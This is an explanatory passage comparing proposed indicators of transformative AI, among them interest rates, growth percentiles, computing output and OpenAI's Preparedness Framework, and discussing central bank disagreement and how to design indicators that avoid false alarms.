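Acting on an indicator requires deciding how far it must move and what to do when it does. Most proposals leave out at least one of these decisions.

| Proposal | What it tracks | Threshold | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Long-term real interest rates | No fixed level; the benchmark is 30% growth or extinction | Forecasters expect AI sooner |
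| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Growth in output and productivity, among others | 80th and 95th percentiles of simulated growth | The lab reports mild or strong evidence |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Computing and AI output | None | Finance ministries and central banks adjust their plans |
| OpenAI's proposal for public tracking | Progress towards AI that improves itself | None | The public is better informed |
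| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | A "critical" level of ability | OpenAI tightens security |

The Stanford thresholds depend on how unusual a reading is compared with the past, so the lab can estimate how often they will give false alarms. But growth at the 95th percentile isn't necessarily dangerous. Growth that reached the 30% benchmark would certainly be significant, but by then a warning would be of little use. OpenAI's framework is tied to the danger itself, and it was the only one of the five that led to action in 2026. The company restricted Astra on preliminary evidence, without waiting for any effect on the economy. It also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

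Central banks would have trouble agreeing even on whether a trigger should lead them to raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch describe a split at the Federal Reserve. Michael Barr, one of its governors, expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest and has modestly increased his estimate of it. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Korinek and McKelvey warn that a central bank accustomed to slow growth and easing inflation could be unprepared if AI began to compete with workers and measured growth suddenly rose.

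Waiting for several indicators to agree would reduce false alarms, but only if they don't share a cause. An investment boom can raise interest rates, electricity use and computing at once, so a rise in all three is weak evidence of transformative AI. The evidence would be stronger if the full cost of an AI-prepared set of accounts, including checking and corrections, fell below a bookkeeper's wage, and firms that used the AI then hired fewer bookkeepers than similar firms that didn't. Higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring spree should affect both groups about equally, so they probably wouldn't explain the difference.
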